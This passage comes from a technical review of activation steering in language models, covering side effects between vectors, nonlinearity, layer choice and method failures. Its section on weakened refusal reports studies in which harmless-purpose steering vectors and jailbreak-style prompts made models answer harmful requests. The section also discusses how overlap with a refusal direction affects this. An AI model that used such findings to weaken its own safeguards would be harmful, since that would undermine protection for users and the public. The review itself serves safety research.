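Two steering vectors can affect each other's behaviours in opposite directions. Suppose activations are two-dimensional, and the steering vectors are $v_T$ = (1, 0) for thoroughness and $v_U$ = (1, 1) for uncertainty disclosure. Suppose the model's output depends on the activation through different directions, $r_T$ = (1, −2) for thoroughness and $r_U$ = (1, 1) for uncertainty disclosure. The effect of a steering vector on a behaviour is then its dot product with that behaviour's direction. Adding $v_T$ raises uncertainty disclosure by 1, but adding $v_U$ lowers thoroughness by 1. Each vector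 still raises its own behaviour, and the cosine between the two steering vectors is 0.71 in either order.

In the real models, the plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit. The best variant reached 23%, but this slightly overstates how well the side effects can be predicted, because the best variant differed between models and could only be identified by measuring the side effects first.

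Symmetry alone doesn't explain such a poor result. A symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in every pair whose two effects have opposite signs, but it could still get 87% to 91% of the signs right among pairs that affect each other. The cosine must also fail to fully capture how large the effects are and which pairs affect each other at all.

### Following the vector through the model

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently, as the small example does. It starts from the steering vector $v_i$ and estimates what the vector becomes a few layers later. It then checks how far the result points along the direction that a probe uses to recognise the other behaviour:

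$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

The matrix $W$ is a linear approximation of the layers in between. Ong and colleagues fitted it to predict later activations from earlier ones in unsteered answers. The vector $r_j$ is the direction of a probe trained on the same answers to predict the judge's score for behaviour $j$. All this takes 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, compared with about 128,000 for measuring the full matrix.

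The forecast was tested on vectors whose side effects it had not used, and only on behaviours that the probes could recognise reasonably well. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases for the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

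The plain cosine gave the correct direction for 66%, 75% and 67% of its largest predictions, and the difference from the forecast could be due to chance. So for predicting direction, the clearest advantage of the new method is that it works for behaviours without a usable steering vector. The sizes of side effects depend mostly on the behaviour being scored, because some behaviours change easily whichever vector is used. A behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but measuring that average requires steering the model many times.

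Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues skipped $W$ and gave the probes the steered model's activations, the correlation was still only 0.33 to 0.45. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 when they replaced the probes' directions with ones fitted to measured side effects. The steered activations therefore contain much of the needed information, but directions that detect a behaviour in ordinary text are poor at extracting that information. The cases of invented things and medical errors showed a similar gap between detection and control.

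### Weakened refusal

Steering for a harmless purpose can make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors on 400 plainly worded harmful requests. One was a compliance vector, built using only harmless instructions to reduce needless refusals, and the other made models answer in JSON. Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers rose from 2% to 38.5% with the compliance vector, and Llama 2 7B's rose from 0% to 11.5% with the JSON vector. The benefits were modest by comparison. Llama 3 refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the compliance vector had little room to help.

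Xiong and colleagues propose two connected explanations, the first of which concerns the opening words of a response. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that starts with an agreeable phrase or an opening bracket usually answers. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, which fits this explanation.

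The other explanation is that steering makes later layers represent harmful requests as if they were harmless. In a late layer, about 60% of the harmful requests crossed the line that had separated them from harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues drew this line on a two-dimensional map of the activations. The mapping method distorts distances, so the 60% doesn't measure how far the requests moved in the original activation space. The evidence for both explanations is observational and doesn't show which change causes the weaker refusals.

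Adding harmful requests to the examples behind the compliance vector reduced the damage in a preliminary trial, but such a precaution may not be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish between preserving unrelated abilities, preserving closely related behaviour and preserving that behaviour under unfamiliar prompts. All five of their steering methods took account of harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

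Steering changed the models' safety scores on plain harmful requests by −0.10 to +0.05, on a scale of 0 to 1. When the same requests came with text meant to get round refusals, steering lowered the scores by 0.05 to 0.30. A developer who tests only plain requests could therefore conclude that steering had not reduced safety.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) attribute weakened refusal to geometry. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then steered six models with CAA vectors for persona behaviours and gave the models harmful requests worded to discourage refusal.

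Steering vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as one for self-awareness, raised the rate of harmful answers, while vectors that pointed along it lowered that rate. One of the vectors that lowered it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests. The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how the vector changed the rate of harmful answers in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest.

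Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before steering, using the same projection that Liu applied to activations. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in the rate of harmful answers by only 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore contributes to the effect, but if it were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The cosine may also be partly a proxy for some other property that these vectors share. Their statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

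The matrix study contradicts this explanation more directly. If overlap governs refusal, vectors closer to the refusal direction should raise refusal more. Ong and colleagues found slightly negative correlations between closeness and the increase in refusal (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), all compatible with zero, with 95% confidence intervals reaching no higher than 0.19. Both teams tested Qwen 2.5 7B, where Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 between the cosine and the rate of harmful answers.

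The two results are more compatible than they look. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused on six sets of mostly harmless prompts, but weakened refusal is easier to see on requests the model readily refuses than on requests for debugging help. They also built their refusal direction from prompts that encourage or suppress refusing, whereas Li and colleagues built theirs by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Steering with Ong and colleagues' 47 to 52 vectors on harmful requests would show whether the strong correlation holds across a wider range of behaviours.

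For now, overlap with the refusal direction appears to contribute to harmful answers in some settings, but a low cosine with that direction is not evidence that a vector is safe. Qwen may also produce the same side effect in another way, because its strictness of refusal changed largely together with elaboration and terseness. In the Gemma models, the safety behaviours were mostly separate from that pattern.

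### Separating entangled vectors

Steering vectors can still interfere with each other's behaviours after being made perpendicular, as the small example shows. Removing the part of $v_U$ = (1, 1) that lies along $v_T$ = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which lowers thoroughness by 2 instead of 1 and raises uncertainty disclosure by 1 instead of 2. To leave thoroughness unchanged, $v_U$ must be perpendicular to $r_T$, the direction on which thoroughness in the output depends. Removing the part of $v_U$ that lies along $r_T$ gives (1.2, 0.6), which still raises uncertainty disclosure by 1.8. In a real model, this would require a good estimate of $r_T$, and Ong and colleagues' probes provide only a rough one.

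Steering personality traits has caused similar problems. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making five trait vectors strictly perpendicular substantially weakened steering. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tried looser and stricter versions of the same idea in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, but the traits still interfered with each other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so choosing a different layer replaces one kind of interference with another.

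The training examples can also cause steering one behaviour to change another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making vectors perpendicular separated warmth from sycophancy more clearly, but that hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, a gap in the data that changing the angle between vectors cannot fill.

Interference is sometimes minor. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness, and in the direction predicted by the correlation between the two. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes training each trait vector with the earlier ones already applied, which made the vectors nearly perpendicular. However, the angle between vectors is a poor predictor of side effects, so tests of the resulting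 behaviour are better evidence of independence.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a single steering vector into its parts. They matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtracted, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, with 16 features and about four active at a time. They steered with each feature and had a language model describe what changed, then filtered out features that were unrelated to the topic, unreliable or redundant. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a vector for medical research text split into parts for cell signalling, treatment, research studies and disease.

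The parts had more consistent effects than the whole vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. For the medical vector at the later Qwen layer, the average similarity between descriptions of what steering had added rose from 0.21 to 0.33. In the exception, the original vector already had a narrow meaning. Some of the improvement came from the filter, since applying it to randomly chosen activation differences also raised consistency, though usually by less.

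Hiramatsu and colleagues also found a hidden opposing part in a vector made by contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones. The vector had little effect on the models' safety, apparently because this part made them reject requests. Removing it changed the models' behaviour clearly at the earlier of two layers and only slightly at the later one. This intervention is better evidence than the descriptions that vectors mix several effects. But a vector that reliably adds talk of cell signalling could still change refusal or reasoning, so a consistent effect doesn't show that a vector has no others.

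*DUNE* (2026) comes closer to testing specificity, using a model that writes image captions. It splits neurons into subunits and switches off the subunits linked to a concept such as cake. At several removal rates, the captions still mentioned more of the other things in the picture than they did after edits to whole neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

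## One vector that steers for four tasks at four strengths

Measuring steering by a slope makes sense only if the effect grows linearly with the strength, and adding vectors together makes sense only if their effects add up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports two experiments in which these conditions fail. In the first, adding one vector steers a model for four different tasks, depending on the strength. In the second, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

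### Scaling and addition

Hewitt tests two claims from a July 2024 research update by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Intensity as scaling" means that the length of a feature's vector represents how intense the feature is, or how confident the model is that the feature is present. If a text might be about Monday but is ambiguous, the Monday vector should be present but shorter. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors, so it represents informal feedback as the feedback vector plus the informal-style vector.

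Hewitt trained the steering vectors by gradient descent with a KL-regularised likelihood objective. This objective raises the probability of example responses that show the wanted behaviour, while a penalty on the KL divergence discourages large changes to the model's predictions. One of the four tasks is negative sentiment. Given a bland request, such as describing a weekly trip to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that another language model judges to be negative.

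The first experiment uses one vector $v_1$ at four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_i v_1$ steers for task $i$ alone. If scaling the vector changed only the intensity of its effect, a different strength would produce more or less of the same task rather than switch to a different one.

A network can behave like this because its later layers are nonlinear. A simple kind of unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it stays at zero until its input $z$ passes a threshold. Suppose steering changes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and three such units drive three tasks:

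$$u_1 = \max(0,\,x-2y),\quad u_2 = \max(0,\,y-2x),\quad u_3 = \max(0,\,x+y-1)$$

Adding (1, 0) activates only the first unit, adding (0, 1) activates only the second, and adding their sum, (1, 1), activates only the third. A combination of units can also respond to only a limited range of strengths. For example, $\max(0,x-1)-2\max(0,x-2)+\max(0,x-3)$ is 1 when the strength $x$ is 2, but 0 when $x$ is below 1 or above 3.

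It isn't very surprising that such vectors exist, since gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers and the 2022 searches had already found vectors that made a model reproduce chosen sentences. But Hewitt's counterexamples to linearity come from common language models and ordinary steering goals. Earlier ones mostly came from small networks trained on artificial tasks, or from concepts like the days of the week, whose circular arrangement a linear probe can still read.

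### Whether optimised vectors count

Olah's claims are about the features a model uses. One could object that gradient descent finds vectors the model would never produce, and that their odd effects are weak evidence about real features.

Hewitt sees no reason to call averaged differences or sparse autoencoder features more natural than optimised vectors. Averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who considers the distinction critical to define naturalness and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples, but grants that such a definition may exist.

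This is a good reply for someone deciding how to steer a model. It is less convincing as a claim about how models represent concepts, because a vector can steer well without being the one the model uses. A plausible definition of naturalness would require the steered activation to stay among those the model normally produces. We would then need to check whether Hewitt's vector meets that requirement at all four strengths.

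Hewitt accepts that the experiments don't rule out some directions being truly linear, and objects only to relying on linearity in general. Over a limited range of strengths, a straight line often describes steering well enough, as in the study of 67 behaviours and Bhattarai and Alhanai's measurements of steerability. But a developer can't predict from that fit what the same vector will do at three times the strength.

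### Curved concepts

Ordinary averaged vectors can also violate the assumption of intensity as scaling. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves were loops for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

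They then moved the model's activation from one average to another in small steps, either along the curve or along the straight line

$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 = h_0 + t\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting average and $h_1$ the final one. The straight line amounts to adding a difference in means, $h_1 - h_0$, with a strength $t$ that rises from 0 to 1.

Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and around the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. A jump straight to Thursday might suit someone who only wants that answer. The unrelated words are a clearer failure, because steering at half strength should produce a weaker version of the same change.

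The problem comes from the shape of the loop. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it isn't close to any of them.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered outputs strayed from a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

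$$d(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is zero when they are identical. Accumulated along the path, the distances were:

| Concept | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The comparison favours the curve, which passes near the average of real activations for every day in between, where outputs are likely to look normal. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more convincing experiment in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The path they found matched the curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ (1 is a perfect match) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search was confined to 32 of the dimensions used to fit the curve, which may have improved the match.

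The method also worked in two dimensions. When a prompt taught the model to treat arbitrary words as positions on a grid, the experimenters could move the model's position vertically with little effect on its horizontal position. But in all these cases, they knew the order of the values and could average the activations for each one. Nobody has an equivalent list of values for sycophancy or corrigibility, so these results can't yet explain why persona vectors fail.

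### A cylinder around each input

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another theory to explain why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others. The theory keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular, which a model with more concepts than dimensions can't meet.

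For each input, they imagine an ideal push from the current activation to one that would make the model express the concept fluently. This push is the axis of a cylinder. A real steering vector is an average over many inputs, so it deviates from the axis:

$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp} + \epsilon$$

Here $v_{\perp}$ is the part of the deviation that lies in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that has little effect. The plane captures the target concept and the strongest influence from other concepts. If the deviation contains more of the target concept than of all the others together, it helps the target concept appear. Otherwise it delays or suppresses it. Gao and colleagues call the helpful regions of the plane "sensitive sectors".

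They argue that an experimenter can estimate how large the deviation is, but can't tell from the steering vector and the axis whether it will help. Different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. For example, if three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could be one unit of each of the first two or one unit of the third. If the theory is right, steering's average effect can be predictable while its effect on a single input is not, even with a very good estimate of the average direction.

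Gao and colleagues tested the theory on 100 concepts from AxBench in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis, both the concept and incoherent text appeared only at higher strengths. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit most other theories, because shrinking part of a vector shortens the whole vector.

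They also compared pairs of inputs. If the axis determined the sensitive sector, inputs with similar axes should need similar strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. But noise in measuring those strengths could hide a relationship, so this null result is weak evidence against one.

The theory doesn't explain Hewitt's first experiment either. If concepts have fixed directions, multiplying a vector by a constant multiplies each concept's component by the same constant. Their proportions stay the same, so scaling the vector shouldn't switch it from one task to another.

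### Sharp curvature

Azizi and colleagues, whose sharp directions offered a rival explanation for anti-steering, measure the departure from linearity directly. They define a loss $L(v)$ that is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. For a small change $\delta$ to the steering vector,

$$L(v+\delta) \approx L(v) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

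where $g$ contains the slopes and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe the curvature. If $H$ and all higher terms were zero, effects on the loss would scale and add exactly. Suppose the curvature along one direction is 0.1. A step of 0.1 then adds only 0.0005 to the loss through the last term, whereas with a curvature of 100 it adds 0.5. In the three models tested, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer.

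The largest part of $H$ has the same form as the matrix $F$ in Luo and colleagues' measure of disturbance, so sharp directions are largely those that change the model's predictions most, whatever the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2.6% of the CAA vector's squared length accounted for almost all the change that steering caused in next-token probabilities during generation.

This suggests a simpler explanation, that removing the sharp part improved the text because the cleaned vector disturbs the model less. Comparing the vectors at equal disturbance would help separate the explanations. But reduced disturbance may not be enough to explain the refusal results. A CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the CAA vector worked less well than cleaning it, giving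 68% at one layer where the cleaned vector gave 98%.

The claim that sharp directions reverse behaviour is less well supported. Azizi and colleagues define the anti-steering rate as the share of inputs where the unwanted word is more likely than the wanted one under steering. The formula doesn't subtract the gap that existed before steering, so a vector with no effect would count as anti-steering wherever the model already preferred the unwanted word. Random directions had rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, within the 53% to 100% range reported for sharp directions.

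### How much ability steering costs

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) measured how far CAA can change behaviour before a model loses too much of its ability. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from the seven behaviours in the original CAA paper, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed behaviour most while lowering accuracy by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests, which covered academic knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. Raj then tested behaviour and accuracy at that strength on new questions.

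| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Under the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still had the intended effect on behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on accuracy. But Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the limit. Suppose steering corrects 3% of 1,500 answers and makes another 3% wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the margin of error is more than one point, so the vector fails. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may partly explain the low pass rate.

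Steering did clearer damage to abilities that the three tests didn't cover. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. The underlying increase in prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with steering strength, measured as the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation. This correlation compares 56 settings with different behaviours and layers, so it doesn't show how quickly one vector does damage as its strength rises. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, but with only 64 questions per setting, the drop was significant in only 14 of the 56 settings.

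Written answers also showed that reversing a vector doesn't always reverse its effect. Raj had a language model score answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77, as expected. For hallucination, both subtracting and adding the vector raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. For refusal, both lowered the average from 2.62, subtracting to 2.25 and adding to 2.51.

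These were ordinary CAA vectors, so Hewitt's optimised vectors aren't the only ones with nonlinear effects. Hallucination scores probably came out as they did because disturbing a model causes more factual mistakes whichever way it is pushed. The evidence is limited because Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and didn't check the scores against human judgements.

### Several behaviours at once

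Developers often add two steering vectors together to give a model two traits, such as formality and concision. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested such combinations on PLUME, a benchmark for adapting writing to a person's preferences. Combining two vectors reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%. Some of the text became incoherent, and one trait could dominate the other.

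One trait can dominate even if the model is perfectly linear. *ORBIT* points out that vectors for different traits differ in length, so the longer one can dominate the sum, and which one is longer changes from layer to layer. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 10 and 2, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the first and 0.20 with the second. Rescaling the vectors to equal length, as Raj did within each layer, solves this particular problem.

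Even when two perpendicular vectors have the same length, their sum is 41% longer than either one, so it is more likely to damage the text. Shrinking the sum back to that length reduces each vector to 71% of its usual strength. A moderate loss of expression is therefore weak evidence against the assumption that vectors compose by addition. Neither unequal lengths nor reduced strength would explain why the sum of Hewitt's two vectors steers for a third task.

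## Methods that fail in other models or at other layers

The sixth assumption behind steering is that the chosen layer is the right one and that the choice carries over to other models. Most steering methods were first tested on only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that none worked reliably.

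### Contrasting late layers with early ones

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It adds no vector and instead changes how the model turns its activations into a prediction. It relies on the logit lens, the technique behind Billa's predictor, which reads a prediction from an earlier layer's activation. From a set of candidate layers, DoLa picks the one whose predictions $q_P$ differ most from the last layer's predictions $q_L$, and gives each token $x$ the score

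$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Between the two layers that DoLa compares, the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of "Canberra" from 0.05 to 0.30. The model would normally answer "Sydney", but DoLa scores "Canberra" at 1.79 and "Sydney" at only 0.29, so the answer changes to "Canberra". The method assumes that factual knowledge enters gradually in the later layers, which would make true answers gain more than merely plausible ones.

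Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of questions where the model preferred the true answer rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B, stayed the same in five models, and fell by 2 to 5 points in three. Some scores differ in the appendix, where one of those three, Qwen 2 7B, improves slightly. Pythia did 3 points worse on a second test, which uses news text. These results overstate DoLa's performance because they use the settings that scored best on the test itself.

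Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced the method, added up the scores of an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which are never positive. DoLa's scores were positive, so longer answers got higher totals. On a measure of how much probability goes to true answers, Llama 1 7B had appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct scoring it reached only 0.52. Da Silva and colleagues got 0.62 without DoLa by adding a constant to every token's score.

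To find out why DoLa failed, they applied the logit lens at every layer. The probabilities of true and false answers both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer contains little information about which answer is true. They describe this pattern as general, so although it fits the failures, it can't by itself explain why DoLa helped Llama 1. The architectural differences they examined didn't account for which models failed either.

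### Vectors that replace worked examples

A model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will usually continue with "small". Function vectors, introduced by Todd and colleagues, are meant to have the same effect when the model reads only "big:". The experimenter records the output of every attention head on prompts with ten worked examples, averages each head's output over the prompts, and adds up the averages for the $n$ most important heads:

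$$v = \sum_{j \in A_n} \bar a_j$$

Here $\bar a_j$ is the average output of head $j$ and $A_n$ is the set of chosen heads. To rank the heads, the experimenter gives the model examples with randomly mismatched answers, inserts one head's average output, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. The method assumes that a few heads encode the task.

To use a task vector, a method from Hendel and colleagues, the experimenter copies the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with five examples and replaces the new prompt's activation with it. The method doesn't depend on particular attention heads, but it assumes that the activation at that layer summarises the task.

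Da Silva and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector passed each level.

| Method | 50% of the examples' accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
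| Function vectors, standard settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These percentages show how often the vectors fell short, but not how often they did harm. They also make the vectors look more effective than they were, since they include answers the model would have got right without any vector.

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. So with standard settings, function vectors missed the 90% level at every layer in four-fifths of combinations. Trying other strengths and numbers of heads reduced that share to about half, so the standard settings caused many of the failures, but none of the settings tried worked for the rest.

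The number of heads required varied widely. For capital cities, using 2 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, the model that Todd and colleagues studied most closely, was nearly enough to get the best result. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Length probably doesn't explain this, because although more heads can make a longer vector, the experimenters also tried strengths of up to 64. The assumption that a few heads carry the task seems to hold only for some models and tasks.

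Task vectors may work better in larger models, since they worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse, so a model that suits one method may not suit the other.

### Choosing a layer from the examples

The layer also matters within a single model. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) used a difference-in-means vector to steer a Llama model with 8 billion parameters towards conscientiousness. Steering at early layers had almost no effect. Steering at layer 15 improved the score, but at some other layers the model did worse than without steering.

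Testing every layer is practical when steering only one, but the number of combinations grows quickly for two or three. TopoSteer therefore chooses layers from the example activations alone. For each pair of examples, it takes the difference between the two activations, after rescaling each of their numbers to a similar spread. It treats these differences as points and joins them all with the shortest possible total length of line, a shape called a minimum spanning tree. The layer's score is that length:

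$$s_l = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tree}} w(e)$$

where $w(e)$ is the length of line $e$. If the differences are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the tree has lines of length 3 and 4, and the score is 7. Adding the same vector to all three points leaves the score at 7, but doubling them raises it to 14.

TopoSteer steers at the layers with the highest scores, where the pairs differ most from one another. This is surprising, because Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets where the positive and negative activations were well separated. Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer's score rises and separability falls when the examples spread out while the two groups' averages stay fixed. The two criteria can therefore disagree, but the proof doesn't establish which one picks better layers.

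They compared the criteria on six persona datasets. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, in percent, when steering at one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Most separable layer | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
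| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

In three of the five models, steering at the most separable layer was no better than steering at a random one, and in Qwen 3B it was worse than not steering. But Bhattarai and Alhanai found that their signal-to-noise ratio helped predict the best layer for a behaviour, so the evidence on whether separability can guide the choice of layer is mixed.

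The evidence for the spanning tree is weaker than the evidence against separability. The large gain in Qwen 3B comes from a variant that first scales every difference to length 1. This discards the lengths, although the paper's main argument for TopoSteer is that earlier criteria overlook how far the differences extend. When the standard version steered Qwen 3B at two or three layers, the score fell to about 61%, below the unsteered score. In Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B, all the ways of choosing a layer gave nearly the same result.

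Nguyen and colleagues also used a strength of 1 throughout. Because the vectors' lengths vary from layer to layer, some layers may have performed poorly only because the steering there was too weak or too strong.

On average, a method that learns from trial runs which layers suit which prompts still did better than TopoSteer (81.3% compared with 78.9%), but it took about twice as long.

### A different layer for each input

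That rival builds on Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, who argue that no single layer suits every input. They prove that this is possible with a small artificial model. Its activations have two numbers, and between layers 1 and 2 it replaces negative numbers with zero. If the result at layer 2 is $(x, y)$, the amount of the wanted behaviour is

$$u = 2x - 0.75\min(y, 4) + 0.75\max(0,\, y-12) - 1$$

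The CAA vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. One input has the activation (1, −32) at layer 1 and (1, 0) at layer 2, which gives $u = 1$. Steering it at layer 1 changes the layer 2 activation to (2, 0) and raises $u$ to 3, while steering it at layer 2 changes that activation to (2, 4) and lowers $u$ to 0. Another input has the activation (1, 16) at layer 1 and also starts at $u = 1$, but steering it at layer 1 lowers $u$ to 0 and steering it at layer 2 raises $u$ to 6. An anti-steerable input may therefore need to be steered at a different layer.

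Gadgil and colleagues compared steering at the best layer for each input with steering at the best fixed layer, using 13 of the datasets from Tan and colleagues. Choosing the layer for each input raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 7B Chat and by 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. These figures overstate what a developer could gain, because they come from picking the best of 32 or 40 layers after seeing the results.

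A fairer test uses a small network that predicts the layer from the prompt alone. The table shows the network's results on new questions. An input counts as steerable if its slope is positive.

| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Steerable inputs, fixed layer | Steerable inputs, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
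| Qwen 3 32B | 0.23 | 0.99 | 52.4% | 78.2% |

The gains in the two older models are 19% and 12%, far below the 55% and 86%. The gain in Qwen 3 is much larger, but the fixed layer had barely worked in that model.

The predictor may be choosing layers for their bias towards "Yes" or "No" rather than finding the layer where the model represents the behaviour. In many of these datasets, the wording of the statement reveals which answer matches the behaviour, and Tan and colleagues found that vectors often push more easily towards one of the two. If the vectors at some layers favour "Yes" and those at others favour "No", the predictor could succeed by choosing a layer that favours the matching answer. Checking whether its choice of layer depends on the matching answer would test this.

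The method also helped with longer answers about truthfulness and safety, where such a bias matters less. But for safety in Llama 2, the share of steerable inputs rose only from 48% to 56%. The experimenters measured the probabilities of prewritten answers, so even these results don't show what the model would write.

### A push that fades after a few layers

The seventh assumption is that later computation leaves the change in place. A steering vector can also fail because this is false and its effect disappears before it reaches the output. A model can also recover later, in the words it writes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or angry the story was, from 0 to 10. Probes predicted these ratings accurately from the activations, but adding the happiness probe's weights at a single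 layer didn't change the ratings.

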